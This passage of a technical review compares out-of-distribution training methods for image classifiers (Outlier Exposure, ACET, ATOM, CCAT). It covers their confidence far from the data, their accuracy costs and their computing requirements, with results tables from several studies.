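Rashid and colleagues plot confidence at increasing distances from the data for small artificial problems. With two classes on a line, the logits of an ordinary network keep growing away from the data. With two classes in a plane, the confidence of an OE classifier falls at first outside the data, but a zoomed-out plot shows it rising again farther away.

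Each test of the image classifiers used one fixed distance from the data. The first multiplied uniform noise by 10,000, giving an average pixel value of 5,000. The second added a step of length 10,000 in a random direction, which moves each value of a colour image up or down by about 180 and so also covers negative values. Outlier Exposure (OE) and a classifier with an extra class for outliers were trained on 300,000 photographs, and the results were averaged over five runs.

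The table gives the FPR95, which here is the percentage of these inputs that the classifier accepts. The columns for valid noise are for uniform noise between 0 and 1.

| Trained on | OE, valid noise | OE, noise × 10,000 | OE, random direction | Extra class, valid noise | Extra class, noise × 10,000 | Extra class, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 56.6 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
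| Fashion-MNIST | 11.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.1 | 53.5 | 100.0 |
| SVHN | 0.0 | 99.4 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Ordinary classifiers accepted at least 99.4% of the scaled noise on every dataset. They accepted almost as many inputs in random directions, except perhaps on SVHN, where the main paper reports 99.8% and the supplement 92.8%. OE made little difference at this distance. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained with OE rejected all the valid noise but accepted all of it after scaling. Its AUROC on the scaled noise was 0.036, so a distant input almost always got higher confidence than a photograph.

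The extra class helped in some runs and not in others. The reported error of 20 points around an average of 20% or 80% is what five runs would give if, in each run, the classifier accepted either all the distant inputs or none. This fits the theory, since distant inputs are safe only if the extra class's logit grows fastest in their direction. On MNIST the outcome depended on the direction. The extra class caught all the scaled noise but almost none of the inputs in random directions.

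PreLoad, a network by Rashid and colleagues, has an extra class whose logit is made of squared features. It accepted none of the distant inputs in either test on any dataset.

A brief search found no measurements from 2025 or 2026 of how confidence changes with distance from the data in classifiers trained on outliers. *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) calls such training a widely adopted strategy.

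### Three meanings of reach

The claim that low-confidence training works beyond its training outliers can mean that it works within the epsilon-ball, across the valid image range, or at all distances up to infinity. Success in one of these regions doesn't imply success in the next.

An epsilon-ball test checks whether a small change to an outlier can make the classifier confident. Attacks provide evidence and interval bounds can provide proof, but only for the balls tested. The ACET classifier for SVHN passed this test on noise but gave more than 95% confidence to half of the near-white images.

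For a classifier that reads image files, the most important question is whether it is uncertain about every image in the valid range that shows none of its classes. This is also the hardest question to answer, because the balls cover almost none of that range. Researchers can only sample the range, using noise, overexposed noise or other image collections. CCAT's rejection of attacked noise is also evidence from sampling.

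Low confidence very far from the data doesn't guarantee low confidence within the valid input range. Rashid and colleagues also tested DDU, a detector that fits a mixture of Gaussians to an ordinary classifier's features and flags inputs that have low density under that mixture. It rejected every input at a distance of 10,000, but on MNIST it accepted 81.3% of uniform noise and 97.5% of smooth noise with valid pixel values. Meinke and colleagues point out that CCU, which provably becomes uncertain far from the data, has no advantage over OE on outliers closer to the data than, for example, uniform noise.

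A classifier's confidence in the limit toward infinity matters for inputs without a fixed range, such as raw sensor readings. Only a proof about the architecture can establish this limit, and Meinke and colleagues list OE, ACET and ATOM as methods without one. A test at any finite distance can mislead, because a classifier like the MNIST one trained with ACET would typically pass on scaled noise at 10,000, and even at $10^{14}$, and still become certain farther out.

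## What the training costs in accuracy and computing time

Low-confidence training gives a network a second task in addition to classifying its own images, so it always takes more computation and can reduce accuracy. In most experiments, training on sampled noise or unaltered photographs has barely reduced accuracy, while training on photographs altered by an attack has reduced it by one to nine percentage points. Test error also depends on the network, the length of training and chance, so only classifiers from the same study can be compared fairly.

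### Test error after training on noise

Hein and colleagues used the same network and training schedule for all three classifiers on each dataset. The table gives the test error in percent.

| Trained on | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| SVHN | 3.53 | 3.50 | 3.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.87 | 8.87 | 8.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.97 | 32.74 | 32.24 |

Hein et al. (2019) conclude that the training does not impair generalization. On the colour datasets, the largest loss of accuracy was 0.77 points, for CEDA on CIFAR-100, or 77 more mistakes on 10,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, ACET made 43 fewer mistakes than ordinary training. Without repeated runs, either difference could be due to chance. On MNIST, CEDA raised the error by almost half, but only from 51 mistakes to 74.

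### Accuracy after training on photographs

Meinke and colleagues measured the accuracy of the CIFAR classifiers they had retrained with OpenImages photographs as outliers. They also trained ordinary and OE classifiers on Restricted ImageNet (ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal), with the remaining ImageNet photographs as outliers. The table gives the test accuracy in percent.

| Trained on | Ordinary | OE | ACET | ATOM |
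|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 73.0 | 68.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 96.3 | 97.1 | – | – |

Outlier Exposure (OE) lost at most 0.13 percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training, and it did slightly better on the animal images. With Tiny Images as the outliers, it reached 95.5% on CIFAR-10, half a percentage point above the ordinary classifier.

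ACET and ATOM reduced accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, the ACET classifier made about a third more mistakes than the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, the ATOM classifier lost nine percentage points of accuracy, but it was the only retrained classifier that resisted the attacks on all the main test sets. The retrained CIFAR-10 classifiers show, however, that losing accuracy did not guarantee robustness.

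The densely connected networks published with ATOM reached 95.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained with ATOM and 91.5% when trained with ACET. The comparison includes no ordinarily trained network of the same type, so it doesn't show how much either method reduced accuracy.

Training on guaranteed bounds can reduce accuracy even more. The 2020 method that minimizes interval bounds on the whole classifier reached about 87% on CIFAR-10. Part of the loss comes from using a shallow network, which the method needs because the bounds become loose in deep ones. When Meinke and colleagues ran the 2020 method's code on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. Their own method, which computes bounds only for the discriminator, reached 95.0% on CIFAR-10 and 77.2% on CIFAR-100, about the same as ordinary training.

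### Why noise is nearly free and attacked photographs are not

The loss appeared when classifiers were trained with ACET and ATOM on attacked photographs, even though the attack radius was only 0.01. Neither the attack nor the photographs explain it on their own. Hein and colleagues trained on noise attacked within a radius of 0.3 and lost no accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Meinke and colleagues trained on unaltered photographs and lost about a tenth of a point.

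A network can tell blurred noise from photographs by a single property, such as the absence of edges. Units that respond to this property can make the logits equal on noise without affecting the units that distinguish cats from dogs. An attack within the epsilon-ball doesn't turn noise into a photograph, so the network can still recognize the noise after the attack.

Unaltered photographs of other objects look more like the training images, but the OE penalty need not change the classifier's decisions. The ideal OE prediction mixes the true class probabilities with the uniform prediction, which adds the same amount to every class. This lowers the confidence but leaves the most probable class the same wherever labelled images occur at all.

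Keeping confidence low on attacked photographs also requires the logits to change slowly around each outlier. Suppose the gap between two logits has an average slope of 0.1 per pixel value. An attack that changes all 3,072 values by 0.01 can raise the gap by 3.1. If the leading logit gains this much on all nine others, the confidence rises from 0.10 to 0.71. To limit the confidence to about 0.23, the average slope has to fall to about 0.033.

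A network can flatten its logits near noise without changing its outputs on photographs. But the units that respond to an outlier photograph probably also respond to the labelled images, so flattening the logits near the outlier flattens them on the labelled images too. This makes it harder to tell apart classes that differ only in fine detail, such as the oaks and maples in CIFAR-100. These studies don't test this explanation directly, but it fits the finding of Augustin and colleagues that training on attacked outlier photographs also made ACET more robust on labelled images.

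### The accuracy of CCAT

CCAT attacks the labelled images, so one would expect it to reduce accuracy more than methods that attack outliers. Stutz and colleagues compared it with ordinary training and two versions of adversarial training, one that attacks half of each batch and one that attacks all of it. The table gives the test error in percent before any rejection.

| Trained on | Ordinary | Adversarial, half of each batch | Adversarial, whole batch | CCAT |
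|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| SVHN | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.3 | 16.6 | 19.4 | 10.1 |

CCAT had the lowest error on MNIST and SVHN. On CIFAR-10 it raised error by 1.8 points, compared with 8.3 points for the version of adversarial training that, like CCAT, attacks half of each batch. Exponents from 1 to 12 in CCAT's target gave errors between 9.2% and 10.1%, so the choice of exponent had little effect on clean accuracy.

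Stutz and colleagues also ran adversarial training with CCAT's attack but kept the correct label as the target, which gave a CIFAR-10 error of 16.1%. Changing the target to CCAT's fading label lowered the error to 10.1%. Most of the accuracy loss in adversarial training therefore comes from training the network to predict the correct label throughout the epsilon-ball.

They also report that CCAT is at least as accurate as ordinary training on every dataset once both classifiers reject low-confidence images. This is uncertain for CIFAR-10 because the paper gives two figures for CCAT's error after rejection, 6.7% in its main results and 8.7% in a comparison of exponents. The ordinary classifier's error was 7.4%.

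### Accuracy on images whose appearance has changed

The test images in these comparisons come from the same source as the training images. In use, a classifier may also receive blurred photographs, images from another camera, or drawings of familiar objects. A change in how images look that leaves their classes the same is called covariate shift.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained two 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with the outlier exposure (OE) penalty, using 597 Tiny ImageNet classes as outliers. OE lowered accuracy by over 10% across test sets of shifted images, and it also significantly lowered accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images.

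Li and colleagues found that OE improved the detection of unfamiliar classes on most of their test sets, but not on MNIST digits. They suggest that the digits differ too much from natural images for the cues learned from Tiny ImageNet to help. Wan and colleagues trained on the same 597 classes and found a large average gain on their far outliers. That average combines digits with house numbers, textures and scenes, so OE could still have failed on the digits.

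Li and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the training objective, which requires the classifier to be uncertain on a large and varied set of inputs. In their view, using a classifier's predictions to flag changes in appearance conflicts with the network's design, because designers build networks to ignore changes that don't affect the class. A convolutional network, for example, responds in the same way to an object wherever it appears in the image. They recommend deciding for each application whether the classifier should label a noisy photograph or flag it.

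Meinke and colleagues' results contradict part of this finding, because OE left accuracy on ordinary test images almost unchanged on all three of their datasets. They did not test shifted images, so their results neither support nor contradict the larger drop in accuracy there. Li and colleagues compared only two classifiers and used one collection of outliers. The weight of the penalty may also matter, as it did in Shah's experiments on apple leaves.

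CCAT's results on corrupted images are also inconclusive. Its average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 8.5%, compared with 12.3% for the ordinary classifier, but this error counts only accepted images, and CCAT rejected many of the corrupted ones. Li and colleagues did not allow rejection, so every wrong label lowered the accuracy.

The ideal OE prediction suggests one way the loss in accuracy could arise. It preserves the order of the classes only where labelled images occur, and a blurred car lies outside the CIFAR-10 training data. If the network has learned to recognize outliers partly by their sharpness or how they were resized, it may treat the blurred car as an outlier and equalize its logits. Small errors in the logits would then decide the label. Peng and colleagues describe the same weakness for detection, but here it would reduce accuracy on images the classifier should get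 right. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation, but varying the outlier collection while keeping everything else fixed would help to check it.

### Counting passes through the network

Training on an image takes a forward pass to compute the logits and a backward pass to compute the gradients. Each PGD step also needs both. The table gives the number of these pairs of passes relative to an ordinary training step on one batch, assuming plain PGD and as many outliers as labelled images. The numbers are calculated from the training procedures, not measured.

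| Training | Images that the attack alters | Passes with 40 attack steps | Passes with 5 attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 1 | 1 |
| CEDA, or OE from the start | none | 2 | 2 |
| CCAT | half of the labelled images | 21 | 3.5 |
| Adversarial, whole batch | all labelled images | 41 | 6 |
| ACET | all outliers | 42 | 7 |
| RATIO | all labelled images and all outliers | 82 | 12 |

Hein et al. and Stutz et al. both trained with 40 steps. Hein et al. state that ACET has a similar complexity to adversarial training, which is consistent with its step count.

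CCAT takes more computation in practice than the table suggests. Its attack uses backtracking, which adds a forward pass at every step. Stutz and colleagues treat 40 such steps as equivalent to 60 plain ones, so CCAT needs about 31 passes per batch instead of 21. They also trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, twice as many as Hein and colleagues. The CCAT run therefore took about 6,200 times the computation of one ordinary epoch, compared with 4,200 for ACET, although CCAT takes less computation per batch.

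ATOM also takes extra computing time because it scores 400,000 candidate outliers before each epoch of 50,000 labelled CIFAR images. If a forward pass takes half the work of a forward-backward pass, the scoring is equivalent to 4 forward-backward passes per batch. Training on the labelled images and the 100,000 selected outliers adds 3, so ATOM would need about 7 even without an attack. Each attack step adds 1.

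OE requires the least computation of these methods when it only fine-tunes a trained classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers normally for 100 passes through the training set, then fine-tuned them with OE for 10. The fine-tuning often used roughly 800,000 outliers, or 1.6 for each labelled image processed in that phase. It therefore adds about 26% to the computation of the original training, whereas training from the start with as many outliers as labelled images would double it.

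Using fewer attack steps reduces computing time almost in proportion, but it may weaken the training. When Stutz and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, 40 steps found errors on 60.9% of the images and 2,000 steps found them on 60.8%. But for CCAT on SVHN, 40 steps missed most of the errors that longer attacks found. Using fewer steps is therefore riskier for ACET and CCAT, which both aim for a flat output around their training points. These attacks were on finished classifiers, so they don't show how well training with fewer steps would work.

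Testing can take more computation than ordinary training. The attacks by Meinke and colleagues take about 6,400 pairs of forward and backward passes per outlier, counting each Square Attack query as half a pair. Their main CIFAR-10 test has 3,300 outliers and so takes up to 21 million pairs, equal to 420 epochs of ordinary training on CIFAR-10. To limit the computation, they used at most 1,000 images from each set of outliers.

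### Outlier collections, training hours and larger images

CEDA and ACET need no stored outliers when they generate noise during training, whereas the 80 million Tiny Images take up about 246 gigabytes uncompressed, at 3,072 bytes each. The 50,000 images that Hendrycks and colleagues found nearly sufficient take up only 154 megabytes. The same number of images at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, would take up 7.5 gigabytes.

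Loading the images also takes time, so Meinke and colleagues used Tiny Images, which loaded faster than OpenImages, for their repeated runs and for a comparison of network sizes.

They report that their own classifier, trained with the OE penalty on batches of 128 labelled images and 128 outliers, took about 4 hours and 20 minutes for 100 epochs on CIFAR with one Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of passes through the network, ACET with 40 attack steps would take about 91 hours, or almost four days, on the same network and card. The discriminator that provides their guarantees took another 16 hours to train, but they found that a tenth of that training would have been enough for CIFAR.

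Larger images take more computing time and memory. On Restricted ImageNet, holding the same batch of 256 images required four Nvidia V100 cards, and training a 50-layer network took about 15 hours. Each card also had to receive the same mix of labelled images and outliers, because batch normalization on a card with only outliers would use the wrong averages.

Meinke and colleagues call ACET and ATOM "infeasibly expensive" at ImageNet resolution and left both out of that experiment. Scaling their 15 hours by the pass counts gives about 315 hours, or 13 days on the same four cards, for ACET with 40 steps on Restricted ImageNet. With five steps, the estimate falls to about 53 hours. Full ImageNet has several times as many training images, so training with 40 steps for the same number of epochs would take months. A laboratory with more hardware could run either version, but it might need several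 runs, because ACET and ATOM sometimes produced almost no robustness even on small images.
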